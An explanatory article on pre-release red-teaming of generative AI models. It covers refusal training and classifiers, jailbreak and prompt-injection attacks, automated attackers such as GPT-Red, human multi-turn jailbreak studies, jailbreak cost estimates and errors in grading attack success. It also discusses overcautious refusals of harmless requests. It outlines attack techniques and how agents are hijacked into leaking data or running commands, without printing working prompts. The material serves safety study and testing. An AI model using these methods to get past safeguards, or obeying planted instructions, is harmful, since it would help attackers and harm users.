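# Red-teaming generative AI before release: what it can and cannot find against jailbreaks

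## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the purpose of testing before release

Red-teaming a generative AI model means attacking it on purpose, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before hostile users do. Generative models produce text, images or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. Most requests are harmless, but a model that can explain chemistry to a student can also explain it to someone who wants to make a weapon. Developers therefore add measures against misuse, called safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets the model to give help the safeguards should have blocked. Developers search for jailbreaks before release because afterwards anyone with an account can search for them too.

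### How safeguards block a request

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on how to answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an additional, more specific training signal for safety. An automated classifier used a written rubric to sort each answer into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (evasive or rambling, for example), disallowed content, or a safe answer that was not a refusal. Training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering a set of safe ones. This gives the model a strong tendency to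 refuse harmful requests, but unusual prompts can still overcome it. OpenAI described its models as "brittle on unsafe inputs" after RLHF.

A classifier is a smaller automated system that works alongside the model, reading prompts, outputs or the model's internal activity and blocking what looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, builds them. The team writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that separates permitted content from restricted content. The rules might permit an explanation of high-school chemistry, for example, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example requests and answers of both kinds, and the team varies them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques before training the classifiers on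 the resulting examples. One classifier reads the prompt. Another scores the answer as the model produces it and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix a weakness in that design. A classifier that checks only the answer can miss disguised harmful content, because the disguise may make sense only alongside the prompt. Their replacement checks both together. To save compute, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones (about a tenth of the traffic in one version) to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. In the final version, the first classifier works directly on the model's internal activity.

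A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak but be useless. The survey *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "How to kill a python process". This is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, but an overcautious model may refuse it because of the word "kill". Sharma and colleagues measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on ordinary Claude traffic, while the later system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of such traffic. The developer decides where to set the threshold. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic chose to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably benign. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these extra refusals a "safety margin".

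Other safeguards operate around the conversation or after it. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring among Fable 5's protections. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it explained that it keeps customer data from the model for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and respond to them. Such monitoring may catch an attacker whom the model and the classifiers failed to stop.

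### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which get past a classifier only within its safety margin, so the material they yield is unlikely to be harmful.

A jailbreak's universality matters most when the attacker lacks expertise. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert serious help towards a chemical or biological weapon only if it meets three conditions. It must answer reliably, because a novice cannot check the science. It must help with the vast majority of the questions that come up, because such a project has many steps. Its answers must also be detailed and specific. A jailbreak that works on only one question leaves the novice stuck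 at the next. This reasoning explains why developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks and tolerate some narrow ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce.

The argument is weaker for an attacker who already has most of the skills and needs one more piece. A narrow jailbreak can also have large consequences for the developer. After a report of a narrow jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, a US government directive led the company to suspend Fable 5 for all users for more than two weeks.

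Testers use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak "universal". Sharma and colleagues require success on "the vast majority of queries" in a domain, whereas Cunningham and colleagues write of "a majority". A method that worked on six out of ten questions would meet the looser threshold but probably not the stricter one. Two claims that nobody found a universal jailbreak may therefore not be comparable, and neither rules out narrow jailbreaks.

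### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is a different attack, although people often confuse it with jailbreaking. Suppose a library runs a chatbot with safeguards against revealing the endings of detective novels. A reader who talks the chatbot into naming the murderer has jailbroken it. Now suppose another reader asks the chatbot to summarise a web page of book reviews, and the page's owner has hidden a line telling any AI to recommend his own novel. If the summary recommends the novel, the owner has carried out a prompt injection by planting text that hijacks a model working for someone else.

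Lin and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection by their aims. A jailbreaker wants output that breaches the safety guidelines, while prompt injection diverts the model from its intended task, for example into sending sensitive information to a malicious address. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. Red teams may test for both.

### Why testing needs repair

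Unlike refusal training and classifiers, red-teaming does not act on users' requests. A model that a hundred experts have attacked for a month is as easy to jailbreak as it was before, unless somebody changes it or the safeguards around it. Testing protects the public only if the testers find weaknesses before attackers do and the developer repairs them.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), one of the first large published studies, treats repair as part of red-teaming, which it describes as probing a model for harmful outputs "and then updating the model to avoid such outputs". When an expert tester asked an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 how to make a dangerous chemical, the model supplied the steps. OpenAI then collected additional training data on requests of this kind, and the version it launched in March 2023 refused the same prompt.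 This shows that OpenAI repaired the model's response to one prompt, but not how the model would respond if the same request were worded differently.

Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it has a more modest goal. It wants the company and its safety partners to be the first to find the major jailbreaks, and to fix them before malicious actors can use them. Whether they found a jailbreak first is hard to verify, because attackers who find one have little reason to announce it.

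### From military exercises to language models

Red-teaming is much older than generative AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s when modelling Soviet behaviour; a blue team represented the United States. Computer security later adopted the idea. Its red teams model an adversary and map a system's vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view, whereas penetration testers try to break in. Earlier writers cited in the paper warned against treating red-teaming as an audit, since people who feel audited may share less about possible weaknesses.

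Ganguli and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied the method to language models on a large scale. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, some with safety measures and some without. The researchers also used the workers' choices to train a model that scores harmfulness, and used that model to make safer versions of the assistant.

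By that harmfulness score, assistants with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The most resistant assistants at any size were those for which the researchers generated sixteen replies and kept only the least harmful. The team suspected that these assistants resisted attacks partly by being evasive, which makes an assistant less useful. Classifiers face the same trade-off between safety and usefulness.

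The campaign had instructive gaps in what it tested and how it judged success. Roughly 80% of the attacks came from about 50 workers. No crowdworker tried to obtain malicious code, although the models' training data included computer code. In informal tests, Anthropic staff found successful role-playing attacks that were missing from the published collection. Independent reviewers rated a sample of conversations, but the researchers judged the reviewers' agreement on what counted as a successful attack to be only "poor to fair". The researchers were also unsure whether crowdworkers could tell a dangerous answer about explosives or drugs from a merely alarming one.

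OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to test GPT-4 in areas that a layperson cannot evaluate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* stated that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks still existed at launch, so it recommended monitoring for abuse and a process for quickly improving the model after release.

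### One word for many activities

By 2023 red-teaming had become a public policy term, and the US presidential executive order on AI from that period mentioned it eight times. Feffer and colleagues studied what the term meant in practice. They examined six publicly reported exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat and a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers and read comments from companies, academics and civil society groups to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

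Researchers who reviewed red-teaming exercises and 104 papers found little agreement about what red-teaming involves. Some exercises had a narrow objective, such as finding risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Many lacked a precise threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. Crowdworkers and visitors to public events typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two exercises run by developers lasted six or seven months before release. This affected the findings, because people with little time went for whatever was easy to provoke and might have left harder areas untouched. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition is open to dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that the researchers regarded as unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of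 private information.

All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led developers to decide against release. Developers proposed or adopted remedies, but outsiders often could not tell whether these had dealt with the problems.

Feffer and colleagues' best-known conclusion from this evidence is that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures regulators and the public without a matching gain in safety. But they accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and they observe that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited because they could analyse only what organisations had disclosed and chose the six cases by searching reports and news stories. The evidence supports a complaint about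 vague scope and missing follow-up better than it supports a judgment of how well the testing worked.

### The chain that makes testing a defence

An answer to that complaint has to show how an attack in the laboratory leads to a safer product. The process has seven steps, and a failure at one can make the others ineffective. For example, if a tester finds a jailbreak but nobody recognises it as harmful, it never reaches the engineers who could fix it.

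1. Search. Testers look for attacks, by hand or with automated tools, within a threat model that fixes whose attacks they are imitating.

2. Grade. A grader, either a person or another model, decides whether each response counts as harmful. The share of attempts that the grader counts as successful is the attack success rate, so 20 successes in 1,000 attempts make 2%. Lin and colleagues write it as ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|, where |D| is the number of attacks in the test set and I(Qᵢ) equals 1 if the model complied with attack Qᵢ and 0 if it did not. Studies differ in how they decide between 1 and 0, and their rates may differ for that reason alone.

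3. Infer. The developer judges from the results how the model will hold up in use. This is hardest after a clean result, meaning a campaign that found no successful attack, because strong safeguards and a weak search can both produce one. Much depends on coverage: how much of the space of possible attacks the campaign has examined, by some stated measure.

4. Repair. Engineers retrain the model, train a new classifier, move a threshold or tighten the controls on accounts.

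5. Retest. Testers attack the repaired system. Repeating the old attack shows only that the old attack now fails, so they also need adaptive attacks, which they design or adjust after seeing how the particular defence responds.

6. Release. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may publish a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

7. Keep listening. Monitoring and reports from outsiders bring in the jailbreaks that testing missed. Some developers run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws within a published scope, though many bounties exclude jailbreaks from that scope.

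## How attackers search for jailbreaks: experts, outside testers and automated systems

A red-teaming campaign can find only the jailbreaks that somebody looks for. A chatbot accepts any text a user can type, and often images too, so no team can try everything. Before testing starts, the organisers decide which attackers to imitate, what to attack and how long to spend, and these choices shape the findings.

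### Planning the attack

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works. It breaks each attack into five parts: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness they exploit, and the impact. The actor need not be hostile. In one operation, testers played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.

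The team starts planning from the harm the system could cause, because this is more likely to produce findings that matter outside the laboratory. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it. Testing a small model with encoded messages wastes effort if the model cannot read them. A language model could do more damage summarising patient records than working in a creative writing tool.

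The organisers then decide how much access the testers get. In a chat window, testers see only the replies. A programming interface (API) may also show the probability of each word or let testers edit earlier turns of the conversation. Testers who have the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a chosen answer. Most commercial systems do not allow access to the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple hand-written techniques often worked as well as these calculated attacks, or better. Their most effective attacks combined several techniques against the whole product. In one test, a model that usually refused harmful requests typed as text often complied when the instructions were given in an image.

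A red-teaming finding applies to one version of a model with one set of settings. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of leading models' safeguards for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on two versions of SpaceXAI's model, Grok. Attacks that an expert had put together produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the counts in the other four domains stayed the same or rose. Settings can also change the result, because a model that reasons for longer before answering is generally harder to jailbreak.

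### What the instructions change

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the testers' expertise, the resources available and the definition of harm. Some organisers simply asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks.

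To measure the effect of such differences, the researchers took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, body and mind) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The least detailed named only the broad area of harm, while the most detailed named one specific harm. The same AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version, and the researchers tried every prompt on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a usable response, which another model graded.

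Including examples in the instructions made the largest difference. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with examples and 14.4% without. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). The success rate was 14.9% for medium-length instructions, 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones, although short instructions did better than long ones after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

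Detail had a smaller effect overall. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time at the lowest level of detail, 16.1% at the middle level and 17.3% at the highest. Differences between individual targets were larger than these averages suggest. On GLM-5.2, a relatively well-guarded model, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but naming a specific harm cut this to 5.3%. An organiser who names only the most alarming danger may therefore be testing the model where its safeguards are strongest.

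The study also compared the instructions with the choice of target. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that when a campaign finds little in some area, the result reflects its instructions as well as the model. That conclusion is sound, but the effects are modest. In the statistical model, the measured properties of the instructions accounted for about 6% of the variation, and adding the target, the kind of harm and the source of the instructions raised this only to about 10%.

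The results for length, examples and definitions are also weaker evidence than those for detail, because the researchers did not vary these features independently. Whether a version contained examples depended on which of the five originals it came from, so some other feature of those originals may explain the difference. No human testers took part. The researchers asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models but received no reply, so they did not test those models. This illustrates how much independent testing depends on the developer's consent.

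### From attempts to a record

A generative model's output is partly random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. Testers repeat prompts to estimate how often they succeed. Microsoft's team does much of this work with PyRIT, its own open-source software, which generates variations of a prompt, runs multi-step attacks and scores the answers. People still choose the targets and design attacks on whole systems.

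A finding is useful to engineers only if they can reproduce it. Microsoft's scheme therefore includes the exact procedure along with the weakness and its impact. The company's product teams, rather than its red team, develop the repair, so the record has to make sense to people who were not there. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), testers recorded their main tactic, the time they took, the model's randomness setting and their reasons for attacking as they did for each successful jailbreak conversation. The published collection holds 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 per conversation.

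### Automated red-teaming as a loop

An automated system repeats the tester's work at a scale people cannot match. It needs an attacker model to write prompts, a target to answer them, a grader to grade the answers, and a way to return the grades to the attacker. In the simplest version, the attacker revises its prompt based on the target's reply. Feffer and colleagues relied on such a loop because their prompts did not work without revision.

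A more ambitious version trains the attacker itself through reinforcement learning, with the grader's judgment as the reward. In an earlier system, OpenAI had one model generate goals, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, and trained a separate attacker to achieve them. The reward came from moderation models and rule-based checks.

An attacker that learns from reward may find one trick and keep repeating it. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, observed that existing methods typically produced either varied or effective attacks, but rarely attacks that were both. They separated the choice of goals from the search for ways to reach them so that the system could improve both variety and effectiveness.

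OpenAI's current attacker, GPT-Red, is far larger. The company trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. GPT-Red mainly hunts for prompt injections. Its targets are AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as web search, and its usual goal is to make an agent leak private data or run harmful commands. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training cycle that runs as follows:

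1. The system picks a task, a target model and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one search result or one file.

2. GPT-Red receives a goal and drafts an attack. It can try the draft on the target, study the response and revise before submitting a final version.

3. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns a reward of zero.

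4. The target resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the target earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.

5. Training updates both models, and the cycle begins again.

In this arrangement, called self-play, the attacker and defender improve by competing. GPT-Red trains against many defenders at once so that it learns to probe for a model's particular weaknesses rather than just memorise the quirks of one opponent.

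OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) compares its automated attack system, GPT-Red, with human testers on prompt-injection scenarios that the system had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked a working AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. An early version found a class of attack in which planted text imitates the target model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red.

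Much of this strength comes from persistence. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an untrained attacker did better by revising one attack based on each response than by making separate attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries. In the scenarios that people had also attacked, OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single try and did better when it could query the target.

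The 84% comes from a comparison that OpenAI ran itself, on its own copy of the scenarios, using only prompt injections, so it does not measure skill at jailbreaking. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. These are closer to jailbreaks, but overriding a developer's instructions is still a different task from getting sustained help with a weapon. GPT-5.6 Sol also trained with GPT-Red, so its low failure rate is weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attackers.

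### People against automated attacks in 2024

Two years earlier, human testers had done better than automated attacks. Li and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, studied four defences that had performed well against automated attacks, each protecting a version of a small language model, Llama 3 8B. They gave experienced red-teamers 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to try in an ordinary chat window. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester only partly succeeded, another started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A language model then checked the successes that reviewers had approved.

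The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a request as successful if any of the six worked. The human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. On the fourth defence, a closed system called CYGNET, people succeeded with 70.4% of requests, while its developers had reported 0% for the automated attacks they tried. Li and colleagues warn against comparing those two figures directly because the test conditions differed.

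Of the human testers' successful HarmBench conversations, 91.62% took more than one turn. The automated attacks used a single message, which suggests that conversation gave people much of their advantage. But the testers also had years of practice, and several of them worked on each request. The study had no group of humans restricted to one message, so it cannot separate the effect of being human from the effect of being able to reply.

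Automated results were a poor guide even to which defence was better. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than one of its rivals, but the human testers broke it more often. The findings date from 2024 and concern a small model without additional classifiers, so the percentages do not describe current products. *Automatic LLM Red Teaming* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) still criticised automated methods for relying on fixed templates or single-turn attacks, and proposed training an attacker to plan over a whole conversation.

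### One set of attacks on four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows what an attacker's skill adds when neither attacker nor defender can respond to the other. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some put the harmful request inside a story or document, while others add pressure or false authority, disguise the text, or serve as fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

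The researchers drew 1,000 combinations from these at random. One experienced red-teamer chose another 500, using knowledge of what tends to work. In June and July 2026, the researchers tested all 1,500 on four models with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that round, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

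| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The raw counts understate the value of expertise because the expert's set was half the size. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 46% compared with 1.8%. The expert did not tailor these attacks to any particular model, so the difference came from knowing which blocks to combine and which to leave out.

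The expert method mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Across the two vulnerable models and five domains, the two methods' success rates followed nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order). This suggests that a low-effort random search can show developers where the safeguards are weak, although it will badly underestimate how weak they are.

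"None found" means only that none of these 1,500 fixed attacks reached the 75% threshold on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Narrow jailbreaks would not have counted, and the automated grader missed some real successes. Because of cost, the researchers also excluded every method that revises an attack in response to the target, though they acknowledged that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The result is good evidence that the two models resist common public techniques in combination, but little evidence of how they would hold up against a patient attacker who adapts.

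The exercise shows that an outside tester can run the same test on competing developers' models. Developers themselves usually compare a new model with their own previous one, as FAR.AI notes in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

### How much effort the first jailbreak takes

If every model will eventually be jailbroken, the useful question is how much work that takes. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, reported success in jailbreaking all the frontier models. He also said that developers' work on safeguards had made the attacks significantly harder. A record of only success or failure would not have shown that progress. Testers can measure effort in hours or money, and either figure depends on who is attacking and with what tools.

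The number of hours needed to break a defence is easy to understand but hard to measure well. In the 2024 study, the average time to a successful attack ranged from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes across the four defences and had no consistent relation to how often attacks succeeded. One reason may be that these averages left out failed attempts. With a 30-minute limit, a defence that took hours to break would have shown up only as fewer successes. A fair measure needs a longer limit and must include the time testers spent on failed attempts.

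Money raises similar problems. The averages in the table divide the researchers' spending by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. A real attacker may need only one, but has to make sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who picks combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, drops those that work on fewer than half, and tests the rest on 103 requests in all. The attacker stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

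C = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

c is the price of one attempt and s is the share of combinations that pass the eight-request screen, so the square brackets give the average number of attempts per combination. N is the number of combinations in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both stages, so N / W is how many the attacker tests before finding one that does. R is 1 if the successful combinations are all different, and larger if many are near-copies.

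Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the screen, one in a hundred passes both stages, and R is 1. The attacker tries 100 combinations, averaging 17.5 attempts each, for a total of $175.

By this method, a universal jailbreak cost from $102 (chemistry) to $206 (cyber) for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search found none for biology on either model. Skipping the screen would raise the cost from $102 to $719 for chemistry on Grok, and from $307 to about $3,300 on Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 rather than $206 for cyber on Grok because it uses the simple average cost per find, so such prices are comparable only when calculated the same way.

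When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers instead set W to about 3, the highest value still plausible at 95% confidence after no successes. This gave $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least that much to find it. The same figure appears for biology on Grok and Gemini. It reflects how much searching was done, so it cannot rank the models in which the search found no jailbreak. It also assumes random search, and an expert or an adaptive attacker might pay far less.

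FAR.AI's headline claim that costs varied more than a hundredfold compares the $58 average from the first calculation with this $14,200 minimum from the second. The second method gives Grok a median of $164 across the five domains, so the gap is still at least 87-fold.

### What different searchers miss

Skilled jailbreakers may have less success when a request requires specialist knowledge they lack. Li and colleagues also used 43 questions to test a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The red-teamers, who lacked technical experience in biosecurity, struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The red-teamers' success rate was again higher than that of the automated attacks, by 25.6 percentage points over all six combined, but lower than their own rate on the general requests.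 The researchers suspected that an attacker with specialist training would have done better.

FAR.AI paid for two experts to review each of its 180 technical questions, which made up half of its requests, but its testers did not check whether the models' answers were accurate. Microsoft's team brings in specialists when it cannot judge an answer itself. It finds AI graders less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science than on simple matters such as hate speech.

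Testing also has gaps in the languages it covers. The human testers in the 2024 study were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well, even though the later stages of training had used only English. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less written material need further study. Translating the prompts is not enough, because what counts as harmful can differ between political and cultural settings.

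Automated systems miss different problems. In the 2024 study, the six automated attacks had more trouble than people with some categories of request, such as harassment and bullying. A trained attacker also pursues only the goals it is given and learns only from successes that its grader recognises. Microsoft's team found that new capabilities can create harms for which no test set exists, such as telephone scams that a persuasive model could run. To explore that case, its testers connected a language model to speech software and built a working demonstration. An automated attacker could have searched for more ways to make the model cooperate, but only after someone had thought of the scam.

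## Deciding whether an attack succeeded, and how serious it is

A grader has to decide whether the response to an attack is harmful enough to count as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that meet this bar. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported this rate. The rate treats all successes alike, so a developer also needs a way to judge which jailbreaks are serious.

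### What the rate depends on

Dividing successes by attacks leaves out several choices that the testers made. With those choices written in, the formula is

ASR = (1 / n) × Σᵢ [max(gᵢ₁, …, gᵢₖ) ≥ t]

n is the number of harmful requests in the test and k is the number of tries at each. gᵢⱼ is the grader's score for the response to try j at request i, and t is the threshold for success. The square bracket equals 1 if the best score for a request reaches the threshold, and 0 if it does not. The model determines the responses, but the testers choose the requests, the number of tries, the grader and the threshold.

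Suppose testers make two tries at each of three requests and the grader scores the responses from 1 to 5. The scores are 1 and 3 for the first request, 5 and 2 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the third. If an attack succeeds when either try scores at least 3, the success rate is 67%. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts the rate to 33%, and so does keeping the threshold at 3 but counting only the first try.

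An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the number of tries allowed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt. In November 2026, this was 5.7% for requests about chemical weapons to Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker's figures for prompt injection allow 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, by this measure, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

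If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 5.7% chance per attempt would become about 59% over 15 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a request that the model always refuses doesn't raise the chance of success, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

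A success rate also depends on how strong the attacks were. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 4.4% would mean little without the 86%, because weak attacks could succeed that rarely against a model with no classifiers. The drop from 86% to 4.4% means the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

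MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, has a jailbreak benchmark that compares how often a model gives acceptable answers without an attack and under attack, using the same graders for both. MLCommons calls the difference the "resilience gap". A model that scored 95% normally and 70% under attack would have a gap of 25 percentage points.

Comparisons between separate studies rarely have such controls. According to Wan and colleagues, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues argued in 2025 that comparing two success rates is not justified if the studies define success differently. Readers often cannot check whether the definitions differ. Of the 76 papers in the review, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or let the grader decide what counted as harmful.

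### How grader errors distort the rate

A grader makes mistakes even with a clear definition. Suppose a campaign produces 1,000 responses, of which 20 are harmful, a true rate of 2%. The grader catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 18 harmful responses and about 29 harmless ones, or about 47 in total. The measured success rate is 4.7%, more than double the true rate, and about 62% of the flags are false.

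In general,

observed rate = c × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true rate, c is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. When a model rarely misbehaves, almost all of its responses are harmless, so even a small f produces many false flags. In this example, the grader would report a 3% success rate for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

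Testers who know the grader's error rates can work backwards:

p = (observed rate − f) / (c − f)

This recovers the true 2% in the example, but a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the testers believed f was 4% instead of 3%, they would estimate the true rate at about 0.9%. They need a large sample of hand-checked responses to measure f well.

People can also read the 47 flagged responses and discard the false positives. This does not catch the two harmful responses that the grader missed, because they are among the 953 unflagged responses that nobody has a reason to read.

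Wan and colleagues measured such errors. They used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set, to attack two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, in two ways. One attack adds a computed string of characters to the prompt, and the other alters the model internally so that it stops refusing. One researcher labelled all 1,040 responses to the first attack by hand and counted 48 (4.6%) as successes. The team then ran eight automated graders on the same responses. The table compares four of them with the human labels; the rates in the last column are calculated from the counts.

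| Grader | Successes missed (of 48) | Other responses counted as successes (of 992) | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation came fairly close to the success rate from human labels, but only because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out. More than three-quarters of the responses it flagged were not successes according to the human labels. It missed many fake news stories because it has no category for misinformation, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

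These errors affected which model looked safer. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, which is no meaningful difference. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look less safe. Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

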